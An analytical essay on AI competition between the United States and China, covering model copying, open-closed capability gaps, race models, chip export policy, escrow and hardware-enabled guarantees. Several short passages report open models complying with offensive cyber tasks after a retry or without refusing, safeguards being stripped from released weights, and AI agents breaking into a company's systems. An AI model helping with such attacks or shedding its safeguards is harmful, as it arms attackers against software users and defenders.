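Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Ho reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude. Developers can copy R1 with about 4 billion tokens, so 100 billion would have been ample.

The investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks copying explains only part of the Chinese success with open models. Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and copying mostly lowers the cost of the last and most expensive stretch towards the frontier. Sequoia expects new enforcement measures to make large-scale copying slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but not to stop state-backed copying. Sequoia invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome, but its point about states agrees with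 what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about theft.

The American government now tests leading Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The White House has also introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework leaves out open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so copied abilities could spread furthest through them.

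### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that model. An earlier estimate put the gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

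The gap grows to six months if catching up means that the open model has to outscore the model it is chasing, not just come close. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch warns that it may be understating the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems.

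*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a narrower study from July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on computer networks. In the main one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it.

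AISI's estimate of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them and a model could have stalled for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. It also says its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

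Other tests found the followers further behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's overall estimate for a model tested in April. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber ability. Epoch used a different measure from AISI, so its figure does not show that the gap AISI found has widened.

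Critics disagree about whether estimates of the gap between open and closed models are too large or too small. The post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It adds that some private tests run open models through outside companies, which may run them badly and so exaggerate the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that CAISI and Epoch both test coding with a simple standard set-up, although developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools.

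None of these figures measures leakage alone. A Chinese model's score also depends on its developer's own research, and most of the comparisons are between open and closed models rather than between the two countries. The figures do show that Chinese companies have stayed within months of the released American frontier. Whether that would reassure Beijing depends on how much military power a few months' lead could bring.

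### When a rival could rely on copying

Leakage reassures a rival only if the rival knows it can copy the leader's AI, expects to be able to keep copying it, has the chips to use what it copies, and can copy faster than the leader advances. A government could misjudge any of these conditions, and a correct judgment could be out of date within a year.

A rival has difficulty knowing how far behind it is because the evidence changes quickly and conflicts. In May 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers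 then found it still far behind those models on offensive cyber tasks. A minister in Beijing could have concluded from the benchmarks that China had caught up, and from the tests that it had not. The minister could not have learned from either what the American companies had built but not released.

The easiest leak for the leader to stop is a rival training on its model's outputs. A company can restrict its best model to chosen customers or keep it for its own use, which leaves the rival no outputs to train on. The rival could still steal the weights, but that might depend on one well-placed insider, whom the leader could catch, so a spy service that succeeded last year cannot be sure it will succeed in the month when it matters.

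Chips are the condition China looks least able to meet. Ho thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. He is much less sure about the longer term. A rival short of chips would struggle to build on a stolen model, so it would have to keep stealing.

The rival also has to copy faster than the leader advances. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. Most published figures, including those from Epoch and AISI, are backward-looking and measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A rival that is four months behind by the backward-looking measure may need a year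 to catch up if it has fewer chips, and the forward-looking gap is the one that should worry it.

Suppose the rival always obtains a copy six months after the leader finishes a model, and that a lead worth two years of progress at today's pace would be decisive. At today's pace the rival is safe, since its copy is only six months out of date. If AI made its own development five times faster, the same delay would leave the rival 30 months of today's progress behind, and it would have to cut the delay to under five months to stay safe. Stolen weights could arrive that quickly, but imitation might take longer, because even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train its own model with it.

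A single stolen copy would therefore reassure the rival least when the leader's next model was much stronger. The theft might even alarm the rival, because its engineers could see how much the model helped with AI research and estimate what the leader was doing with the same model and ten times as many chips. Ho says AI's help with AI research is now perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expects that to change within a few years. Until then, leaks may reassure a rival a fair amount, but they would do so less reliably as a decisive lead became more plausible.

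### What race models imply about leakage

Even if leakage made an attack less likely, it could make the technology more dangerous by keeping the competitors close in capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the standard model, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is the level of enmity, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

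Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore tries to overtake if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader does best by choosing Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. A smaller lead therefore lowers the level of safety the leader can choose without the second team trying to overtake it.

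The model has no term for leakage, but one can add it by letting the second team copy part of the leader's capability, which shrinks Δ. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Leakage halves the lead | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leakage halves the lead and the enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
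| Leakage halves the lead and cuts enmity to a quarter | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

If leakage only narrows the lead, it makes the race more dangerous. The argument for leakage as reassurance is that losing is less terrible if the loser can copy the winner's system. In the model, this lowers e, the stakes of the race, and the race becomes safer if e falls by a larger proportion than the lead does. Nobody has measured either effect. The stakes depend on what governments believe, while the lead narrows whether they notice or not, so the danger could easily rise before governments become less afraid of losing.

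Leakage that kept a rival close might make the rival more careful, even while it made the leader less so. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and players took more risks when they fell behind. The risk fell on the player who took it, though, whereas an AI accident in one country could harm both.

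More recent models treat the danger as shared and follow the race over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a company's internal systems become visible to its competitor, earn profits and create risk only when they are deployed, after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a result by Fudenberg and Koh for two firms that face a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but do not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold each other to a slower pace. Espionage would ease that difficulty for the rival but not for the leader.

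The same paper cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts spending towards speed. Leakage would tend to have that effect if it stopped laboratories from dropping out of the race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues for a lead because a state well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of it to spend extra time on making its AI safe. This is a reason to protect a lead only if the state intends to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would, as it has shown little concern about whether advanced AI would do what its makers intend.

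### What better security would cost, and what weak security costs

Better security protects the leader's advantage, so it may also make the rival more afraid. Katzke and Futerman's dilemma is that a rival has less need of force if it can steal the technology, so preventing theft may push it toward force. The change from weak to strong security could be especially dangerous. Suppose the rival is 90% sure today that it can copy whatever the leader builds, and learns that new defences due next year will cut the chance to 30%. In the illustration, it needs to be at least 74% sure to hold off from attacking, so the news alone gives it a reason to attack before the defences are ready.

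A leader that keeps its security weak because it fears war is probably open to sabotage as well as theft, since an intruder who can copy a model's weights can often damage the project too. Criminals and states other than the rival can exploit the same weaknesses.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to protect model weights from "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states), but they also count on the superpowers remaining able to sabotage each other's projects. In principle, a leader could aim for security strong enough to stop criminals but too weak to stop a major intelligence service, though this would be hard in practice. Companies can patch known software flaws, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that disloyal staff and balancing security with productive work are much harder problems. The security of the rival's copy would also depend on the rival's own laboratories.

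A rival's companies may also give away what they copy. Several of the leading Chinese models are open, and AISI points out that once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, monitor their use or restore safeguards that someone has removed. NIST (2026) makes the same point about people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but complied when the testers asked again. Kimi K3 helped the government testers with offensive operations without refusing.

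By October 2026, open models could do real damage. Mozilla publishes the code that repairs security flaws in its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks, triggered by a single click, for about $1,000 each. A leader that tolerates copying by a rival state may therefore end up supplying criminals as well, a few months later. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools, and leakage shortens that time.

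Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. This objection seems stronger when dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, since defenders then have the least time to adapt.

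A leader that chose to tolerate leaks would also struggle to get much credit for it. If it kept the policy secret, the rival could not tell tolerance from carelessness and would have to assume that the leaks might stop at any time. If it told the rival, it would be making an offer that the rival would have to decide whether to believe.

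## Promises to share, access that can be cut off, and transfers that are final

An offer to share calms a rival only if the rival believes it. The leader gives up least today by promising to share after it wins the race, as when Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union.

The illustration of two states dividing a pie each year shows why a rival would doubt such a promise. Suppose the leader's advance has cut the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.1, and the leader has promised to restore it to 0.4 by sharing the same AI. If the leader keeps its word, war is worth 3 pies to the rival, so the leader has to concede 3 and keeps 7. If it breaks its word, war is worth nothing to the rival and the leader can keep all 10. Before the advance, the leader would gladly have made the promise, because a war would have left it with only 5 pies. Afterwards, it gains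 3 pies by breaking the promise, which is everything in dispute for three years. A promise to share later therefore has the same commitment problem that sharing was meant to solve.

### Why signals of good intent prove little

Patell and Guest use a formal model to examine a closely related promise, the leader's promise of restraint. In the model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, such as a public pledge or a costly gesture, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it to trample the rival. Only an aggressive leader would benefit from doing so, and the rival would be worse off than in a war.

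They identify two obstacles that advanced AI makes worse. One, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a signal has to stay credible after the leader has become much stronger. A fine that would hurt a government today may be trivial once AI has multiplied its economy, and foreign governments that could punish it today may no longer be able to. American voters might not mind much if their president broke a promise to an adversary.

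The type-shift problem is that the leader's intentions can change. An election may bring in more aggressive people, or the same people may grow more ambitious as domination comes within reach. In the model, a rival certain of the leader's present goodwill still attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm the rival would suffer from a war divided by the harm it would suffer from being trampled. If being trampled would be four times as bad as a war, the rival attacks when the chance is more than one in four.

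A leader might try to prove its good faith by spending heavily, for instance by giving the rival a large sum of money. This is a sunk cost, because the leader cannot get the money back whatever it does later. Suppose a war would cost the leader 5, and an aggressive leader would gain 20 by trampling its rival if there were no war. A restrained leader would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 25, because peace saves it the 5 and lets it gain the 20. It can match any payment a restrained leader would make, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Patell and Guest prove that this holds whatever the numbers, and that spending spread over later years fails for the same reason.

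A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its word can work. In this example, a penalty of at least 20 makes even an aggressive leader leave the rival alone, so the rival does not need to know which kind of leader it faces. A public pledge creates such a penalty, because a government that breaks it loses some of its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that the loss of reputation alone could outweigh the gains from dominating every other state. They are somewhat more hopeful about deposits that the leader would forfeit if it broke its word.

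### Which findings carry over to sharing

Patell and Guest set aside policies that would stop the advantage from arising, such as keeping the two countries' AI capabilities in balance. Their results therefore apply most directly to a promise to share once the leader has its advantage.

A promise to share is in one respect harder to believe than a promise of restraint. In the model, a restrained leader gives up nothing by leaving its rival alone. But even a leader with no wish to harm anyone would lose something by sharing, including a commercial lead and control over who can use a dangerous technology. So it would always have respectable reasons to delay.

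On the other hand, a rival can see whether chips and model weights arrive, and if deliveries start early, it will notice a missed one while it can still do something about it. It would be harder for China to be sure that American AI could not help to trample it. China would have to know that the systems it had heard of lacked the ability or would refuse, and that no secret systems existed. Patell and Guest think both would be extremely difficult to verify.

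A transfer that the leader completes before it pulls ahead does not depend on what the leader wants afterwards, so neither the power-shift problem nor the type-shift problem applies. But the reasoning about sunk costs still applies to small gifts. A leader planning to dominate its rival would willingly hand over a two-year-old model if that gave it time to finish the next one, so a gift reassures the rival only as far as it changes who would win.

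Patell and Guest's most encouraging finding is that reassurance becomes easier when the rival is unsure of the danger. In the earlier illustration, a rival that counts trampling as a loss of 20 pies attacks if it puts the chance of trampling above about 11%. It would therefore attack at the earlier estimate of one in eight, or 12.5%, which gave even odds to each of its three doubts. If some measure persuades it that the leader would trample in one case out of three instead of one out of two, its estimate falls to about 8% and it waits. If the rival were already certain that the leader would gain the advantage, the same measure would lower its estimate from 50% to 33%, and it would still attack.

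This result also applies to sharing. An unsure rival might need only enough chips or know-how to doubt that the leader could get far ahead, whereas a rival convinced that it was about to lose would need something close to parity. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect its weakness to be temporary, in which case the reassurance has to last only until it catches up. Both points favour sharing early. As the leader nears success, the rival will probably become surer of the danger, and reassuring it will take more.

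A leader could also try to bind their successors by law. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, but they warn that such a law would need careful drafting. One earlier bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no service members and end sooner. A law that obliged the government to keep supplying a rival would have similar gaps. Still, a later president would have to get it repealed or openly ignore it, which would give the rival some warning.

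### What a rival gets from each form of diffusion

How far a rival can rely on shared AI also depends on what it receives. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Form | What the rival can do with it | Can the leader withdraw it? | Can the rival check it? | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model, and train its own on the answers | Yes, at once | Poorly, since the host can weaken or monitor the model unseen | While the host keeps it running and up to date |
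| Exported chips | Train and run its own models | Only by ending future sales, unless the chips contain a remote lock | Speed easily, hidden locks with difficulty | Probably some years |
| Model weights | Run and alter the model, if it has the chips | No | Performance yes, hidden flaws no | Months, or less if AI speeds up AI research |
| Know-how | Build later models, if it has the chips | No | By trying it, though it cannot tell what the leader left out | Until better methods replace it |
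| Joint project | Use the results and learn the methods | The machines, if the leader hosts them, but not what staff have learned | Fairly well, through its own staff, but not secret work elsewhere | While the project lasts, and longer for what staff learn |

Weights are the hardest of these to check. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), techniques for understanding what happens inside a frontier model are not yet good enough for one party to verify it reliably to another. A rival could measure how well a donated model wrote code or solved physics problems, but it could not rule out that the model would give subtly bad advice about submarine design, for example.

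The leader also could not hand over a general model and rely on its refusals to keep the rival's use peaceful. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove such safeguards.

Joint projects are easier to check because the rival's engineers would work on them and see what went into each model. The engineers would also keep what they learned if the project broke up. Abecassis and colleagues rely on a similar effect in their plan for countries other than the United States and China. They think those countries could call home leading researchers, and they count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in them. A partner in a joint project with the United States could also call its staff home, but it would lose most of the computing power if the machines were in the United States.

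### Reassurance against reversibility

The leader's generals and legislators would accept hosted access most readily because they could switch it off. But it would help least with a rival that fears being trampled, since the leader would be most likely to switch it off in a severe crisis. In the earlier illustration, the rival had to be about 74% sure of keeping up with the leader before it preferred peace to war. Even if hosted access kept the rival completely level while it lasted, the rival would still attack if it saw more than a 26% chance that the leader would cut off access in time to gain the advantage. Few defence ministries would put the chance lower than that for a service run by their main enemy.

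Transferring weights and know-how avoids this problem because the leader cannot recall them, but the leader also cannot correct a mistake. A more aggressive future government in the rival state would inherit everything the leader gave to the present one, so the leader now faces the type-shift problem. The leader could share less, or share only models it has already surpassed, but either would reassure the rival less.

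A withdrawal is more dangerous if it takes effect quickly. If a cut-off would reduce the rival's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.1 within weeks, the rival has a strong reason to attack at the first sign of one. Exported chips, however, keep working after sales stop. If they would stretch the same fall over four years, the leader could compensate the rival with ordinary concessions each year, as in the earlier example of a gradual shift. A leader that wants to reassure its rival and also keep a way out should therefore prefer arrangements that it can leave only slowly. This works less well if AI is improving so fast that a rival without the newest chips falls far behind within a year.

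### American chip sales to China

American policy on selling advanced chips to China shows how often the government of a country leading in AI can change its mind. Washington justified the sales on commercial grounds, so they are only a partial test of how a security agreement would fare.

The United States began restricting these sales in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the restrictions to the whole world. In May, days before the extension was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. That left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Singapore. The Trump administration also stopped direct sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025,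 then said in July that it would allow them again.

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions the Commerce Department attached in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the maker sold to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and chips passing through the country on their way to China faced a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that shutting American companies out would help their Chinese competitors.

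From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved shipping nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, Reuters reports. Few had arrived by the summer. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then Beijing was also limiting the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the Chinese government had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend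 less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

In the same week, Washington restricted rented access. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that companies already leasing large amounts to Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. It also cites an estimate that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. Some commercial uses, including social media, are exempt from the rule.

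At the end of November 2026, American law still allowed Nvidia to apply for licences to sell the H200, but the company had stopped shipping it. Most rented access was due to end within three months unless Washington licensed it. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

A Chinese official would have good reason to worry about type shifts after these two years. American policy changed with a new administration, then changed several more times under that administration. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That guarantee is narrow because Trump has two years left in office. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that officials in Beijing see divisions within Trump's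 own administration behind the latest restrictions.

Rented access and exported chips also roughly fit the pattern in the table. Washington gave companies that rent out chips a 90-day deadline, while the H200 chips that had already reached Chinese companies stayed there. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the chips suggests that a rival may turn down a supply it expects to lose, though Beijing also wants to protect the market for its own chipmakers. A treaty meant to prevent a war might be harder to abandon than a licensing policy. But an American government that decided the treaty was a mistake would have much stronger reasons to abandon it than it ever had to stop selling the H200, Nvidia's second-best chip.

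### Computing power in escrow

Patell and Guest explore a way to penalize the leading AI state for breaking its promises. In an escrow, an independent third party holds a party's assets and returns them only if that party meets agreed conditions. The United States could put a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. It would still use them remotely to train and run models, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States trampled on its rival's interests.

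Holding chips in escrow would avoid a weakness of depositing money. The United States would want the money back on some date, and an aggressive leader could wait for that date and attack the next day. Chips can stay in escrow indefinitely because their owner can still use them.

The deposit would have to be very large. In Patell and Guest's model, it restrains an aggressive leader only if losing it would hurt the leader at least as much as domination would benefit it. A leader with a decisive advantage might not care about losing some chips in a distant data centre. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the leader's economy grows and, more speculatively, depositing things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

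An aggressive leader might also take the chips back by force. The host could guard against that by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder than striking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage could probably do it.

Choosing the host may be the hardest part. The owners of data centres in Malaysia or Singapore need American chips and fear American penalties, so Washington can tell them whom to serve, as the American rule on rented chips shows. The United States probably would not trust its chips to a host that could ignore such pressure. International inspection might help. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, considers a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing their contents.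 It finds that verifying how states use data centres to build and run AI may be possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

An escrow could also support sharing directly. The leader could deposit a copy of its newest model with the host, which would release the weights to the rival if the leader broke its promises. The leader would give up nothing while the agreement lasted, and the rival would have a claim to the model that the leader could not withdraw. But the leader would have to replace the copy every time it finished a better model, the rival could not easily tell whether the copy was genuine, and major intelligence services would try to steal it.

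### Chips designed to keep two states level

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the commitment into the chips. Each AI chip would carry an extra processor that could prove how the chip had been used and refuse to run computations that broke agreed rules. A state could not quietly back out, because the chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the parties had signed them cryptographically. A country able to make its own chips could still leave by producing new ones without the extra processor. Leaving this way would take time, giving other states a chance to react, which is what a worried rival needs.

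Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees such chips might provide. A sovereignty guarantee assures a rival that the leader will not build weapons that threaten the rival's survival, which is close to Patell and Guest's restraint. A balance-of-power guarantee assures the rival that neither side will get far ahead in AI. Leaders would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, since they could keep their lead. But Aarne and Petrie expect a lagging state to ask early for a balance-of-power guarantee. A sovereignty guarantee might protect the lagging state against known dangers such as better missile defences, but by the time a new kind of weapon appeared, that state would be too far behind to bargain.

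Several of their designs for keeping two states level bear directly on sharing:

- Limits on how much computing power goes into training a model. These are fairly easy to enforce, but research would continue to make better use of the same computing power, and the state with more chips could run more AI researchers. States would need a cap on total computing power too.
- A rule that the leader must share a new model before using it. Aarne and Petrie think the chips could not easily enforce this without a trusted third party, and they expect states to rely on other kinds of pressure.
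- A mutual veto, in which each side can shut down much of the other's AI computing power by withholding a licence that the chips need in order to run.

With the veto, a leader could still cut off its rival, but it could expect to lose its own data centres the same day. Aarne and Petrie think states would rarely use the veto, and that its main effect would be to let the lagging state insist that the leader slow down or share. The danger is that one side might secretly bypass the lock on its own chips, then switch off the other side's data centres while keeping its own running. That would leave the victim worse off than if there had been no agreement.

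Their most interesting idea for avoiding the conflict between reassurance and reversibility is what they call controlled deployment. The leader would send its model to protected chips that the rival owned. The rival could use the model in private, and the leader could not take it back. But the rival could not copy out the weights or remove the safeguards, so the leader would keep some control over how the model was used. The copy would still go out of date, like any other one-time transfer.

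All of this depends on both sides trusting the hardware. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and say a suspicious state might accept only a design it had helped create. If the two sides could not work together, each chip could carry two security processors, one from each side, and lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed.

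Inspectors would also have to look for tampering. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, which might deter large-scale cheating. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model might take only one compromised chip, and the same inspections would have a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

The chips do not exist yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Data centres would still contain many ordinary chips, which inspectors would have to count or governments would have to retire. Beijing would also have to put the extra processors into the domestic chips it hopes will replace Nvidia's.

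## The objection that shared capability becomes the rival's leverage

Transfers that the leader cannot take back would reassure a rival most, but their permanence is also the main reason to oppose them. Once a rival had the leader's model weights or methods, it would be stronger and could use them to press for further concessions. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this problem for territory, which is valuable in itself and also makes its owner stronger in war. His results support part of the objection to sharing AI and contradict another part.

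### Giving ground in small slices

In Fearon's model, two states divide a territory, and one of them makes all the demands. To match the objection, let that state be the rival. Each year goes as follows:

1. The rival moves the border without asking.
2. The leader accepts the new border or goes to war to reverse it.
3. If there is a war, the winner takes the whole territory for good. The odds depend on last year's border, because the rival has not had time to turn its new land into military strength.
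4. If the leader accepts, each state enjoys its share for the year, and the new border sets next year's odds.

Let x be the rival's share last year and p(x) its chance of winning a war now. The discount factor δ works as before, and c is what a war would cost the leader. The leader accepts a new rival share y if

(1−y) + δ[(1−p(y))/(1−δ) − c] ≥ (1−p(x))/(1−δ) − c

The left side is the land the leader keeps this year plus the discounted value of being able to fight next year from a weaker position. The right side is the value of fighting now.

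Fearon proves that a leader that foresees endless demands will still not fight at the start if neither state likes taking risks, the states can divide the land as finely as they like, and a little more land never brings a sudden jump in the chance of winning a war. Each year the rival takes the largest slice that the leader will accept, and the leader accepts because no single slice is worth a war.

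In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and the leader gives up c(1−δ)² of the territory each year, where c is its cost of war. The leader therefore loses land faster when war would cost it more. If δ is 0.9 and c is 1, it gives up 1% a year, so a rival that starts with half would own everything after 50 years. If c is 10, it gives up 10% a year, and the process takes five years.

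The leader gives up land more slowly when it knows that land brings power. If the odds of winning a war did not depend on the border, the rival could take 10% of the land in the first year and then nothing more. Because they do, the rival needs ten years to take that much, but it keeps taking land after that.

The final division of land depends on how much each gain in territory raises a state's chance of winning a war. Suppose equal shares give equal chances. If each additional 1% of the land adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning, the rival's gains stop at 70% of the territory. If each 1% adds two points, a rival that starts with half takes everything within 26 years, while one that starts with less than 40% has to concede land until it has almost none. Fearon calls the first situation defence dominance and the second offence dominance. He shows that the same pattern holds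 under other bargaining procedures, provided either state can choose war in any year and the border keeps moving in one direction.

### When the leader fights

War reappears as an outcome of the model if a small concession brings a large military gain. Fearon mentions mountains, rivers and the Golan Heights, where a little ground could give its owner a big advantage.

Suppose the rival holds half the territory but would win a war with probability 0.65. If all the territory is worth 10 and war reduces each side's payoff by 1, fighting is worth 0.65 × 10 − 1 = 5.5 to the rival and 2.5 to the leader. Keeping half forever is worth 5 to the rival, so it will fight unless it gets more. But suppose even a tiny concession would raise the rival's chance of winning to 0.7. If the leader conceded, it would keep about half the land this year, worth 0.5, and face a war next year worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2,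 or 1.8 today. The total of 2.3 is less than the 2.5 from fighting now, so the leader fights. Both states would prefer a permanent border that gave the rival 60% to war, but the rival cannot commit to stopping there once its odds have improved.

The jump in this example is only five percentage points, and with these numbers anything above about three would be enough. The more the leader cares about the future, the smaller the jump has to be. A very patient leader will also fight over land that the states can only divide into fixed pieces, however small. In both cases, war happens only if one state's share is well below what its strength could win. When the two states are evenly matched, the border stays where it is.

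Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with suggesting another possible source of jumps. Leaders may not think in finely graded probabilities. They may believe they have a chance with what they hold now but would certainly be crushed if they gave up any more.

Later work qualifies these results. Powell shows that the jumps cause war the same way other large, rapid shifts in power do, and Chadefaux shows that the peaceful result can fail if one state is more patient than the other.

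### From territory to AI

Theft of AI closely fits Fearon's sequence of moves, because the rival takes something and the leader must decide whether to retaliate before the rival has had time to use it. Offers fit less well, because the leader chooses what to give. In either case, the objection holds only if four things are true.

**AI capability gives its owner power.** The best evidence so far comes from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could find software flaws on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. An intelligence service with such a model could have kept some of those flaws secret and used them.

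The same model might not help much in a war between nuclear powers. Fearon notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons have given defence the advantage among the major powers. If they are right, a series of AI concessions should end in a stable balance. The objection is much stronger if one capability, such as finding submarines, would suddenly change the odds of winning.

**The leader cannot get the capability back.** A state that has lost land can try to reconquer it, but a war could not reliably recover model weights or know-how. The rival could hide copies of the weights anywhere, and the know-how is in people's heads. However, a leader that shares a model still has it, unlike a state that cedes land.

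**The rival will use the capability to demand more.** In the illustration of two states dividing a pie, a leader that shares nothing cuts the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.1 and concedes nothing from next year on. If the leader shares just enough to prevent an attack, the rival's chance falls only to about 0.32. War next year would then be worth about 2.2 to the rival, so the leader has to concede about 0.22 of the pie each year.

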